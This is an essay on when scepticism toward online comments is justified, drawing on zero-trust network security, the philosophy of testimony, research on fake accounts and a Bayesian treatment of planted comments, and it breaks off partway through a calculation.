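# Zero-trust reasoning about online content: when scepticism toward comments and claims is justified and when it becomes an error

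## Zero trust, from computer networks to comment sections

Zero-trust reasoning is the policy of giving an online claim no weight until someone has independently verified it. The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network grants no one access based solely on where they connect from. For readers, the policy applies to testimony, which is any statement that someone else offers as true, including anonymous comments.

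Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council plans to close the high street to cars. By evening the article has forty comments, nearly all hostile. One commenter writes that the council's own study found the closure would add four minutes to ambulance journeys. Another, who signs as the owner of a shoe shop on the street, says a trial closure last summer cut takings by a third. Several write that nobody in the town wants this. The reader has met none of the commenters, and some may be bots. What, if anything, can the reader learn from the forty comments?

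### The security model

For a long time companies protected their computers with a firewall that separated the internal network from the internet. Anyone who got past it could reach most of what lay inside. Kindervag (2010) argued against this arrangement in *No More Chewy Centers*, a paper for the research firm Forrester. The title plays on an old saying in the trade that a network should be like an M&M, crunchy outside and soft in the middle. Kindervag's main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a firm that supplied software to the American credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords, sold credit reports to a crime syndicate, and set up a laptop that let the buyers keep downloading reports for two years after he left the job. The thieves took about 30,000 identities. A stronger firewall would not have helped much, because the passwords were valid.

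Kindervag proposed dropping the distinction between trusted and untrusted networks. He argued that security staff "must stop trusting packets as if they were people" (packets are the small units in which data travel). They should treat all traffic as a threat until a check shows otherwise, and replace the old motto "trust but verify" with "verify and never trust".

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is the official US standard, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. It traces the idea, which is older than the name, to a Defense Department design called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its place on the network. Under the standard's model, the system evaluates each request separately. When an employee's laptop requests a file,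 software called a policy decision point estimates how likely it is that the employee is who the login indicates, and considers the state of the laptop, the time and the location. If the result is good enough, the system opens a connection to that file only, with the fewest privileges the task needs, and monitors the session until it ends.

Rose and colleagues contrast this with an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then treated as trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever it protects.

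People who borrow the term "zero trust" tend to overlook two details of the standard. Every request starts with no trust, but the system then grants valid requests based on its level of confidence, which is a matter of degree. Rose and colleagues also state that uncertainty can be reduced but not eliminated. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has had to explain that zero trust "does not mean distrusting every employee".

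### From packets to claims

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applied zero trust to information in March 2020 and argued for letting in the flood of claims and leaving individuals to check them. He asked "how much more value might there be in embracing the deluge?" His essay compares the old system of gatekeepers, the newspapers and officials who decided what the public would hear, to a walled town. His main example is a Twitter thread of 1 March 2020 in which Trevor Bedford, a member of the Seattle Flu Study team, reported that the genome of a local coronavirus case strongly suggested six weeks of undetected spread in Washington State. No official data showed this yet, and Thompson credits the thread with hastening social distancing on the West Coast.

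Kunal Anand, chief technology officer of the security company Imperva, went the other way in the same year. In The Hill's *The only way to manage disinformation in the 2020 election*, Anand wrote that "trust must be removed from the equation". A later version of the idea comes from Tomas Okmanas, in *Restoring trust online* (2025), who wants a shared knowledge base for news outlets and social media platforms. Human experts would set its rules, AI would flag suspicious claims, and a blockchain, a ledger that nobody can quietly alter, would record each check. Okmanas, a co-founder of Nord Security, concedes that for human moderators to judge every item is "an increasingly impossible task". (Anand and Okmanas both come from companies that sell security, so neither is a disinterested witness to the need for more of it.)

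On 31 December 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said he expected trust to depend increasingly on who shares a picture, because its appearance is no longer a reliable guide to whether it is real, The Keyword reported. His view is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of established reputation that Kindervag wanted network engineers to stop relying on.

So the borrowed label covers conflicting policies. It also resembles a cruder policy, blanket distrust, which treats all content of a given kind as equally suspect, even when there are signs that a particular item is reliable. A high-school student told a visiting speaker, who recounted it in the Santa Barbara Independent, "we don't believe anything we see online." A network that followed this rule would reject every login, including valid ones.

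### Three questions about one comment

The comments under the high-street article raise three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the author is who they appear to be, and whether the opinion is widely held. With the ambulance figure, the question is mostly whether it is true. With the shoe-shop owner's comment, it is also who wrote it. "Nobody in the town wants this" is a claim about how many people share a view.

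Each question needs different evidence. The reader can check whether the ambulance figure is in the council's study, regardless of who posted the comment. They can walk down the high street to see whether there is a shoe shop, and ask its owner whether the comment is genuine. Neither check shows what the town thinks. For that the reader needs a survey or something like one, because forty real residents who all make true statements could still be unrepresentative of the town.

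Knowing who wrote a comment does not settle whether it is true. A genuine shop owner may be wrong about why takings fell, and an impostor may quote the study correctly. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same distinction for pictures and video, and recommends that the person checking begin with one bounded claim about a file. A valid manifest, a record attached to the file, can support an account of who handled the file, but it does not establish that the event in the picture took place.

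Proposals for restoring trust online often answer only one of these questions. Okmanas, for instance, suggests that platforms could confirm that a poster is a real user, not a bot, without revealing the person's name. That would help with authorship, but a verified person can still be wrong about the facts.

### Four things to do with a doubtful comment

A reader who doubts the ambulance comment can suspend judgement, holding no view on whether the closure would slow ambulances. The reader can discount the comment, giving the claim less weight because its source may be unreliable, without treating it as false. A more drastic response is to believe the opposite, that ambulances will be fine, on the ground that people like this make things up. Or the reader can dismiss the commenter and stop listening to them on every subject. Taken strictly, zero-trust reasoning requires only that the reader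 suspend judgement.

The computer scientist Stephen Marsh encountered the difference between doubt and disbelief while trying to express trust as a number that software could use. As Marsh recounts in *Can We See It?*, a scale from 0 to 1 had no place for distrust, which is more than a low level of trust, so Marsh chose a scale from –1 to +1. Zero means there is too little information to judge either way, and negative values mean actively expecting the other party to work against one's interests. Marsh and a colleague, Mark Dibben, named the range just above zero "untrust", meaning some trust but too little for the task.

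The scale measures trust in people, but it also works fairly well for claims. Suspended judgement is at zero, discounting is above it, and believing the opposite is below it. An unknown commenter starts at or near zero, and moving them in either direction takes evidence.

Suppose the reader now opens the shoe-shop owner's profile. The account was created yesterday and has posted the same paragraph, shoe shop included, under articles in three other towns. This is a strong reason to doubt that a local shopkeeper wrote the comment. The report of lost takings was useful only as first-hand experience, so the reader can now set it aside.

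The discovery that the comment was fake is no reason to believe that trade held up during last summer's trial. Someone campaigning against street closures would claim lost trade whether or not trade had fallen, so the comment is not evidence either way. It would suggest that trade held up only if its source tended to make such claims when they were false, and few sources are that reliably wrong. The discovery also has no bearing on the ambulance figure, which another account posted. It does not show what the town thinks either, because a campaign can push an opinion that most residents already hold.

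Reasons for dismissing a speaker can be just as narrow. Suppose one of the forty, posting under a real name that half the town would recognise, is viciously abusive about cyclists. A reader may well decide to skip that person's comments, but the abuse has no bearing on whether a figure they cite appears in the study.

The consequences of being wrong matter as well. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that a score from software that detects synthetic media may be enough to move an item up the review queue and still be "far too weak for a public accusation". Similarly, a reader's hunch can justify opening a profile without justifying the reply "you're a bot". *You are a Bot!* (2023), the first large-scale study of such accusations on Twitter, calls for research into how dismissing human opinions as "bot chatter" affects public debate.

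### Kinds of account

Part of the trouble is that "bot" has several meanings. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), Gorwa and Guilbeault complain that researchers and policymakers use "bot" and related terms for everything from automated accounts to recommender systems and web scrapers. They say the word leaves unclear whether a thing is software or partly a person, what it does on a platform, and what purpose it serves. People also use "bot" as an insult in online arguments. The table gives the senses that matter for a comment section, with invented examples from the high street.

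| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | An account run wholly or partly by software | An account that posts the bus company's delay notices under every traffic story |
| Troll | Someone who posts to provoke a reaction more than to make a point | A commenter who proposes banning pensioners from the street, and enjoys the replies |
| Sock puppet | An extra account through which someone pretends to be another person | A resident who objects under her own name and then agrees with herself as "Dave" |
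| Inauthentic account | An account that misrepresents who runs it or why, whether a person or software writes the posts | A car-park company's employee who poses as a retired nurse |
| Astroturfing | Organised posting made to look like spontaneous opinion from many unconnected people | A trade association that gives twenty members a script and asks them not to mention it |
| Base rate | The share of a population that has a property, before anyone examines a particular case | If 5 in every 100 accounts on the site are inauthentic, a reader should expect about two among forty |

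These categories overlap but are not the same. "Dave" is inauthentic because he is a sock puppet, even though no software is involved. The bus company's bot is authentic as long as it discloses that it is a bot, and a troll may be who they appear to be.

People confuse five properties of comments: automated, AI-written, paid, foreign and false. The delay notices are automated but can still be true. A resident who writes poor English may have a chatbot draft a complaint, then post it by hand and mean every word. The press officer of a disability charity is paid to comment and may know more about kerb heights than anyone else on the page. A traffic engineer in Utrecht is foreign, but her account of what happened when her own city closed a street is worth hearing. False comments often come from other people, such as the neighbour who half remembers the ambulance figure and posts the wrong one.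 That neighbour is local, unpaid and sincere, and QUT's *Explainer Paper*, a university guide to misleading information, points out that people who share misinformation often believe it.

Anand's article merges these properties easily. It moves in three consecutive paragraphs from accounts that are probably bots to foreign adversaries to fake news, then asks whether anyone can stop "this malfeasance", in the singular. But evidence that an account is automated is not by itself evidence that its posts are false, and the share of accounts that are automated can't be used as the share that are paid or foreign.

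### What a network can do and a reader cannot

Zero trust works in networks largely because mistaken refusals are easy to fix. An employee who is wrongly turned away can enter a code from a phone and try again, losing only a few seconds. Kindervag expected software to do much of the checking so that it would not become a burden, and Stratechery attributes the model's success to "zero transaction costs". The organisation also knows in advance what counts as valid proof of identity, because it issued the passwords and keeps the list of staff.

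Rose and colleagues apply their principles to work within an organisation or with its partners, and "not to anonymous public or consumer-facing business processes", because an organisation cannot impose its internal rules on general internet users. Comment sections are public and often anonymous, so the standard that gave zero trust its official form excludes the setting to which later writers applied it.

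A reader cannot demand further proof of identity from a comment, as a network can from a user. Refusing to believe a claim can also do harm if the claim is true and matters soon. Someone who gave Bedford's thread no weight until official figures confirmed it would have lost time to prepare. When readers do check a claim, they usually replace one person's testimony with another's. To verify the ambulance figure, a reader opens the council's study and, without measuring any journey times, takes the word of its engineers, who took the word of whoever recorded them. This is usually a good exchange, because the engineers are far better placed to know than an anonymous commenter.

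In *Who to Trust Online*, the Substack writer drmick describes an argument with someone who had linked to a false claim that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recalled its COVID-19 PCR tests because they could not tell the coronavirus from influenza. drmick replied with three fact-checking articles and a warning to be careful about sources. The person asked, "Well, how do I know if I can trust you?" drmick was at first inclined to be snarky, then to admit that the question was legitimate.

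## When a stranger's word is a reason to believe

Philosophers writing about testimony have disagreed since the eighteenth century about when being told something is a reason to believe it. Some hold that the hearer needs evidence that that kind of speaker tends to be right. Others hold that people may take each other's word unless something counts against it.

### Earned trust and default trust

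Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we rely on witnesses only because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. He thought people mostly remember things well enough, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught in a lie. Our confidence in testimony should therefore depend on how reliable it has proved. Hume was suspicious when witnesses contradicted each other, were few or of doubtful character, had "an interest in what they affirm", hesitated, or insisted too forcefully.

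Hume had something like a zero-trust rule for gossip. In country towns, he wrote, two young people of equal rank had only to meet twice for the whole neighbourhood to say they would marry, because everyone enjoys being first with such news. He thought sensible people ignore these reports until better evidence confirms them. But he applied the rule only to this kind of report, because people had a known motive for spreading it, and he called reasoning from testimony in general necessary to human life.

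The position that grew out of Hume's essay is called reductionism. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Epistemic Vigilance* as the view that a belief taken from testimony counts as knowledge only if the hearer can justify accepting it by other beliefs, which came from perception or inference. Scholars disagree about whether Hume himself held this view. O'Brien (2020) finds a different view in Hume's earlier remarks on historical testimony and concludes that Hume was not a "Humean" about testimony.

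Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, started from the opposite position. Sperber and colleagues recount his view that God gave people two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what they are told. Reid thought people were entitled to act on both. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* treats the disposition to believe as a rule that a hearer can override. The disposition has no limits in children, but adults learn to resist it. Tyler Burge gave the modern version, on which we may accept whatever is intelligible and presented as true unless we have stronger reasons not to. Such a reason is called a defeater, because it cancels or weakens the support that testimony would otherwise give.

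The philosopher Tony Coady raised the objection that reductionists find hardest to answer. Checking witnesses' reports against the facts requires facts learned without witnesses, and nobody has nearly enough of them. Someone who has lived on the high street for thirty years has never timed an ambulance, and knows their own date of birth only because others told them. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady argues that we rely on testimony too widely for anyone to justify doing so without appealing to testimony. Hume could appeal to the pooled experience of humankind, but he knew most of that through testimony too.

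Coady also argued that people could not communicate unless many of their beliefs were true. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* disputes his reading of Hume and favours Hume's account. Even if Coady is right, this second argument is little help in judging a comment section, because most human speech could be true while most of one thread was false.

Elizabeth Fricker asks more of the hearer than Reid does and less than Hume does. On her view, the hearer must monitor each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, but need not show that testimony in general is reliable. Much of this monitoring happens below awareness, and Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, quotes her term for it, "sub-personal". A hearer has plenty to monitor face to face, but a reader of a two-line comment from an unknown account has little more than its wording and a profile.

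Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that for testimony to justify a belief, the speaker's statement must be reliable and the hearer must have some positive reason to accept it. In her best-known example, a hiker sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English, which records that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the writer's planet. The hiker has no reason to doubt the diary, but also no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or whether their "English" means what ours does. Lackey concludes that the hiker is not justified in believing the diary, even if it is true. Readers know far more about people who comment on local newspapers than the hiker knows about aliens, so the second condition is easier to meet online than the example suggests. It still rules out believing a comment merely because nothing seems wrong with it.

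### The argument for zero trust

The case for giving comments no weight is most interesting when it starts on Reid's side, because it then has to take away a trust that people were entitled to. It can be set out like this:

1. A hearer may take a stranger's word by default only when there is no defeater.
2. Anonymity, identities that cost nothing to replace, and incentives to deceive are defeaters.
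3. These apply to every unverified online comment.
4. So no unverified online comment supports belief.

Reid and Burge would both accept premise 1, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. A hearer who loses the default is in the position Hume thought everyone was in from the start, and can still have reasons to believe, such as the commenter's record or agreement from people who have no connection with the commenter. The argument also has to assume that only verification can replace the lost default. A defender might reply that weighing such reasons is a kind of verification. That makes the argument work, but the policy is then just to ask for reasons, which Hume already recommended.

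*Liars and Trolls and Bots Online* (Harris, 2023) provides the best support for premise 2. People normally have a practical reason to tell the truth, because falsehoods damage their reputation. Someone who posts under an invented identity escapes most of that damage, because it falls on the persona and they can open another account.

Levy describes a case from July 2020, when the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced that an anonymous colleague, whom she had in fact invented, had died of COVID-19. Followers of the colleague's Twitter account, @sciencing_bi, believed that it belonged to an anthropology professor of Hopi descent whose university had made her teach in person. *Sock Puppetry in Online Communication* describes how McLaughlin staged conversations between the fake account and her own.

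Anonymity is the weakest of the listed defeaters. Levy points out that some people hide their names because an employer might retaliate, and that academics with secure posts would know little about the working lives of insecurely employed academics if nobody wrote about it on Twitter. Harris accepts that concealment has honest uses, but adds that vulnerable people seldom need to invent a whole other person. That seems right. Anonymity makes lying easier but doesn't give anyone a motive to lie, so it should count against a comment only when there is also a motive.

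Harris also considers the objection that people who run fake accounts have a reason to post mostly truths, because they want to be believed. Propagandists do build up credibility this way before using it to deceive. Harris replies that an account only has to seem truthful to its audience, and a misinformed audience may trust it more for repeating what they already believe. Besides, most readers see an account once and judge it by its picture and follower count. If it loses its credibility, the operator can easily replace the account.

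These are good replies, but they don't show that every commenter has an incentive to deceive. The incentive has to concern the claim at hand. A shopkeeper who opposes the street closure gains if readers believe that takings fell, but someone who mentions that the library's side entrance has a ramp gains nothing from being believed.

Premise 3 is false as stated. In *Trust in a Social and Digital World*, Alfano and Klein (2019) expect sites built for fast, anonymous posting to behave differently from sites with slower discussion and reliable records of who said what. They note that Reddit alone contains both notoriously toxic communities and surprisingly well-ordered ones. An account with ten years of useful answers on a moderated repair forum is hard to replace.

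A defender of the premise can say that readers often cannot tell which kind of place they are in. *Building Epistemically Healthier Platforms* (Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks, 2024) gives the example of a TikTok search for back-pain exercises. The results mix people who say they are doctors, people who say an exercise cured them, and people who use medical jargon, and viewers cannot tell from the videos which of them know what they are talking about. This is a good reason to trust such results less, but treating the repair forum the same way would be blanket distrust, which the example does not justify.

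What remains of the argument is narrower. A comment loses the benefit of the default when its author could gain by deceiving readers on the point in question and would lose little if caught. (How far to discount it then depends on numbers, such as the share of comments that are fake.)

### Fake persons

Suppose the ambulance comment happens to come from a paramedic who has read the council's study and reports it correctly. Harris argues that fakes elsewhere in the thread can still prevent the reader from knowing that what the paramedic says is true.

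Harris uses "fake persons" to mean trolls and bots that post under invented human identities. He worries that they can deceive readers and make them doubt real people. His third, less familiar worry is that fakes reduce the value of the signs by which people recognise each other online, even when a reader believes a true claim from an honest source. Harris compares this to mimicry in nature. When a harmless snake has come to look like a venomous one, an observer can learn less from the markings. Similarly, a profile with a British lawyer's description, photograph and posts is weaker evidence that its owner is a British lawyer once fakes can copy all of it.

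Harris's example for testimony is a room full of liars. A visitor who happens to ask the one honest person gets the truth, but could just as easily have asked someone else and believed the opposite. Many philosophers would say this visitor does not know the answer, though they disagree about why. Some say the belief could too easily have been false, and others say that asking around in such a room is an unreliable method. Harris's argument works with either explanation.

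How far this scepticism is justified depends on who is commenting. Harris's example supposes a comment section made up mostly of insincere posts by trolls, and two fakes among forty commenters fall well short of that. He thinks such conditions are common online, but says that whether trolls and bots have in fact interfered with knowledge is an empirical question his paper cannot settle. He cites a study by Gregory Eady and colleagues which suggests that Russian trolls on Twitter had little or no influence on American attitudes before the 2016 election. The fakes also have to be lying about the matter in question. If a car-park company has planted invented shopkeepers in the thread, that is a reason to doubt testimony about takings, but not the remark about the library ramp.

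A person can also have a reason to believe something without knowing it. On a strict view, ten liars among a hundred people may be enough to stop the visitor from knowing, but a stranger's answer is still much better than a guess. Harris says that an honest comment among trolls carries limited weight, which is more than none. His argument therefore supports discounting claims, sometimes steeply, but giving them no weight only where fakes are so common that a claim is as likely to appear when it is false as when it is true.

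The argument is stronger against likes, shares and follower counts. Harris calls these higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is. One fake "like" hardly matters, but a coordinated network can make a bogus story look as if thousands of people had considered it and found it worth passing on. A reader who sees tens of thousands of likes cannot realistically find out how many came from real people.

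Fake accounts can damage trust in other people even among users who don't know that such accounts exist. Harris imagines a user called Tim who has never heard of trolls or bots but meets them every day. Tim will reasonably conclude that people are often unreasonable and unreliable. Fake accounts can also damage trust in a particular group, as when white supremacists posed as Black users on Twitter, apparently in part to discredit Black voices.

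Harris rejects the remedy of believing nothing that fakes might have distorted, because it would shut out people who have no other platform. People also cannot choose whether what they read influences them, even if they only went online to look at family photographs.

### What is left to check with

A reader who looks up the ambulance figure in the council's study is still taking the engineers' word for it. A strict rule would forbid that until someone had verified the engineers, and then whoever supplied their data. If the rule has no exceptions, the checking either never ends or ends in something the reader has perceived. A reader can see whether there is a shoe shop on the high street, but to check the ambulance figure first-hand they would have to run a trial closure and spend several months timing ambulances.

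Levy writes that even a scientist who did nothing but check the work they rely on could check only a tiny fraction of it. A 2015 paper that measured the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, and no contributor to such a project can verify what all the others did. Some scientific models have changed so much over the years that nobody can now verify them.

Harris, in *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology* (2024), retells an extreme case of someone applying the rule to the checks themselves. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, was sent to the Philippine island of Lubang in 1944. He had been trained to always look out for faked messages, and he went on fighting for about thirty years. Search parties left newspapers and signed photographs of his family, which he took for forgeries. When his brother came and sang a student song through a microphone, Onoda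 thought it a fine impersonation until the singer's voice cracked with emotion, which he took as proof of a fake. Any check on whether the war was over gave him another message to suspect. He accepted the truth only after the Japanese government sent his former commanding officer to relieve him of duty.

A defender of zero trust can limit the rule to comments and exempt councils and newspapers. This stops the regress, and it is probably what most people mean when they say they believe nothing online, but the exemption needs a reason. The reader trusts the council more than an anonymous commenter because officials can lose their jobs and opposition councillors read the reports. The reader learned these things mostly from other people, and so already relies on some testimony before checking any comment. If such reasons can support the council's word, they can also support the word of a commenter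 who has a reputation to lose.

A weaker rule is still defensible, which is that a reader should not believe a claim on a stranger's word alone if the stranger could gain by deceiving the reader about it and would lose little if caught. The reader suspends judgement until there is other support, such as a good record, an unconnected witness or an argument the reader can follow. Meanwhile, the comment can still be a reason to investigate. This rule avoids the regress because it does not require the reader to verify every source before using it.

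### How people decide whom to believe

According to the deception researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people usually presume that others are telling the truth, without thinking about it, until something triggers suspicion: an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that is incoherent or conflicts with known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine thinks this works well because most people rarely lie and a few prolific liars tell a large share of all lies. Constant suspicion would gain little anyway, because people are poor at detecting lies. In a large review that Bond and DePaulo published in 2006, people correctly judged whether a speaker was lying about 54 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent.

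An earlier group of experiments seemed to show something stronger, that people believe a statement automatically and reject it only afterwards, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues are unconvinced, because learning that a Monishna is not a star makes no difference to anyone. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov in which the automatic acceptance disappeared when the statements were ones whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

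Sperber and colleagues propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance" that check for misinformation while the hearer is still working out what the speaker means. They compare it to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone is watching everyone else a little. This watchfulness is usually too slight to notice, but it increases when someone is staggering. They object to theories of default trust, arguing that people who examine a claim only when circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances.

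Levine's triggers partly answer this, though something in the hearer still has to detect a trigger. The two accounts differ mainly over how much mental processing happens before then. It is hard to tell which account better describes a reader who scrolls calmly past forty comments and stops at one.

Levy accepts that people monitor each other in this automatic way, but he opposes the advice to be more vigilant on purpose. He argues that the evidence about whether someone is trustworthy is nearly always ambiguous, so a person who starts looking for bad signs will find them, and will read both shyness and confidence as guilt. A decision to be slightly less trusting therefore tends to become distrust.

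After McLaughlin's confession, the geneticist Michael Eisen said that he and others "should have known". The fake professor, @sciencing_bi, had used stock photographs and asked for donations through McLaughlin's payment account. Levy replies that a real professor who was in hiding and whose partner was McLaughlin, as the story went, might have done the same. Anyone sceptical enough to catch @sciencing_bi would also have disbelieved many honest people. That would do particular harm to members of disadvantaged groups, whom others already believe less than they should.

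Levy supports his claim of a slide into distrust with examples and general findings about confirmation bias, but he does not measure it. His advice is also meant for networks that work well, such as academic ones, and he would withdraw it if fraud became pervasive. He relies on feedback to keep automatic vigilance at the right level, with everyone becoming a little warier when people get caught. Comment sections provide very little of this feedback, so a reader who believed an invented shopkeeper will probably never find out.

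That makes a deliberate rule easier to defend for comments under a newspaper article than for what colleagues say. Levy's argument suggests a rule like the weaker one stated above, which is to consider who would gain from a lie and what they would lose by telling it. Those things are usually clearer than whether a stranger's manner seems a bit off.

### Assertions and arguments

Unlike the claims discussed so far, some comments include supporting evidence or arguments. Sperber and colleagues note that a logical proof is believable even from an untrustworthy source, and so is a claim to speak a few words of French if it is made in French. Levy borrows a distinction from the philosopher Will Fleisher between claims for which an author offers an argument and claims that readers must take on the author's say-so. "The closure will be a disaster for ambulances" has to be taken on say-so. Another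 commenter might write that the ambulance station is north of the river, that the high street leads to the only wide bridge, and that the other bridge has a weight limit, all of which is on the council's map. A reader with the map can check this without knowing anything about the author, including whether the author is a bot.

A link works the same way, but only for someone who opens it and reads what is there. The person who argued with drmick about PCR tests supplied a link, but the linked claim was false.

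Readers can't ignore authorship altogether, because most arguments contain a premise they accept on trust, and an arguer chooses what to leave out. Sperber and colleagues believe that the main function of reasoning is to persuade others and to judge their attempts at persuasion, so they expect people to look for points that favour their own side. A campaigner's argument about the bridges may be correct at every step and still omit the new crossing that opens in the spring. Knowing that a campaigner wrote it gives the reader a reason to look for what is missing, as does reading the replies.

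A bug report can contain some claims that a developer can test and others that rest only on the reporter's word. For example, an anonymous user with no history might report that a photo program crashes whenever a file name contains an apostrophe, and list the four steps that produce the crash. Once a developer follows the steps and the program crashes, the reporter's identity and history no longer matter to whether the crash is real. If the report also says that thousands of customers are furious, the crash doesn't confirm that claim.

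Readers can check less of a product review. Suppose a reviewer writes that a kettle's lid has to come right off before it can be filled, and that the kettle stopped working after three weeks. A photograph can confirm the point about the lid, but readers can't check the failure without buying a kettle and waiting. The maker's rivals would gain from inventing a failure, the maker would gain from inventing praise, and either can open a new account for free, so the weaker rule applies. Thirty reviews that report the same fault are better evidence than one only if the reviewers found it independently. As Sperber and colleagues say of widely shared ideas in general, people who picked up a belief from each other add nothing to the case for it.

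The hardest case is a first-hand report from a war. An account opened last month posts that a shell has just hit the school at the end of the writer's street. Readers have no argument to assess, only the word of someone who says they were there. Both armies have reasons to invent such a report or to deny it, and Harris cites the aftermath of a major geopolitical event as a setting where fakes undercut honest witnesses. An honest witness may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A reader in another country can safely suspend judgement for a day and see whether unconnected people report the same thing. A parent two streets away can't wait that long, and should go to the school or telephone it, even though neither reader yet has good reason to believe the post.

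## How much a comment should change a belief

A reader who has decided to discount a comment still has to decide by how much. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after Thomas Bayes, gives an answer once the reader has put rough numbers on who comments and why. It is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely gives it odds of 1 to 1, and someone who thinks it is 10 per cent likely gives it odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

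odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 3 turns odds of 1 to 1 into 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it provides no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

Giving a comment no weight assumes that its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, meaning that the comment was equally likely to be posted whether the claim is true or false. Most people who ignore comments probably don't mean to assume something that strong about commenters.

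### One comment

One example is the claim that last summer's trial closure cut takings on the high street. Many comments under the article discuss the trial. The reader picks one of these at random, and it says that takings fell.

Suppose that a share m of the comments about the trial are planted, meaning that somebody posted them to push a line whatever the facts. A planted comment says that takings fell with probability c, whether or not they did. The other commenters are honest but fallible. An honest one says that takings fell with probability a if they really fell, and with probability b if they did not, perhaps because the commenter's own shop had a bad month. The likelihood ratio of the comment is:

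[(1 − m)a + mc] / [(1 − m)b + mc]

The top line is the chance that a random comment says takings fell if they did fall, and the bottom line is the chance that it says so if they did not. In this invented example, a is 0.6, b is 0.2 and c is 1, which means that every planted comment makes the claim. The table gives the ratio for several values of m and shows how the comment changes a belief that started at 50 per cent or 10 per cent.

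| Share planted (m) | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 64% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 51% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

Manipulation weakens the evidence quickly but removes it only when every comment is planted. The top line exceeds the bottom line by (1 − m)(a − b), which is positive as long as some commenters are honest and honest commenters are more likely to make the claim when it is true. At m = 0.5, about four independent comments provide as much evidence as one comment from a thread with no plants. At m = 0.9, it takes about 26, and a reader who rounds the ratio for a single comment from 1.04 down to 1 loses almost nothing.

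The ratio is also 1 when a equals b, meaning that honest people are no more likely to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. For this reason, a thread with no fake comments can still be worthless as evidence if nobody in it has a way of knowing whether the claim is true.

The formula also shows that judging a comment to be probably fake is different from judging that it should be ignored, though the two are easy to confuse. With m = 0.5 and even odds on the claim, about 71 per cent of the comments that say takings fell are planted, because planted comments always say it and honest ones often don't. A reader who correctly thinks such a comment is probably fake is still right to raise their belief in the claim from 50 to 57 per cent.

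As with the remark about the library ramp, fake comments weaken only the claims they were planted to promote. If planted comments about the trial never mention takings, c is 0 and the ratio stays at 3 however many there are.

### When to believe the opposite

So far the planters have posted the comment equally often whether the claim is true or false. The comment counts against the claim only if they post it more often when the claim is false.

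A comment saying that takings fell could be evidence that they did not. If takings had really fallen, the council's own figures would help the car-park company, which could use its accounts to post about ambulances instead. Suppose that half the comments are planted, and that planted comments say takings fell with probability 0.2 if they did and 1 if they did not. The probability that a comment says takings fell is then 0.4 if they did and 0.6 if they did not. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67, so a reader who started at 50 per cent should drop to 40 per cent.

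Planted comments reverse the evidence only if the gap between the planters' two rates, multiplied by m, exceeds the gap between the honest commenters' two rates, multiplied by 1 − m. With an honest gap of 0.4, even planters who always post when the claim is false and never when it is true would have to write more than about 29 per cent of the comments. A reader who thinks a tenth of a thread is fake is therefore wrong to conclude the opposite of whatever it says.

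Product reviews come closest to meeting the condition. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022) found that when firms stopped buying fake reviews, their average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose significantly, particularly for young products. Most of the sellers who bought reviews had poor products, so a reader who knows that a review was bought has reason to think worse of the product. A glowing review of unknown origin should still count somewhat in the product's favour, because it might be honest.

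Planting can also make a comment stronger evidence for a claim. If planters posted the claim with probability 1 when it was true and 0.2 when it was false, the ratio at m = 0.5 would be 4, which is higher than the ratio for an honest comment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, made the same point about people who believe things for bad reasons. In a passage quoted in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, he argues that embarrassing believers in flying saucers are evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. Otherwise, the cults are equally likely whether or not aliens exist. *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence* says that faulty reasoning does not produce "antitrue" conclusions that a reader can simply negate. Still, an unreliable claim can sometimes be evidence for the opposite conclusion, as the first title suggests.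 Some sellers put out more praise when there is less to praise, which makes their praise evidence against the product.

### Twenty comments that agree

If comments are independent, the reader can multiply their ratios. Suppose each comment separately has a 25 per cent chance of being planted, and therefore a ratio of 1.75. Twenty comments that all say takings fell have a combined ratio of more than 72,000, which is enough to make almost any claim nearly certain.

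Now suppose instead that there is a 25 per cent chance that one operator wrote the whole run, and a 75 per cent chance that everyone in it is honest and independent. The operator says that takings fell every time. For a run of n comments that all say so, the ratio is:

[0.75 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.25] / [0.75 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.25]

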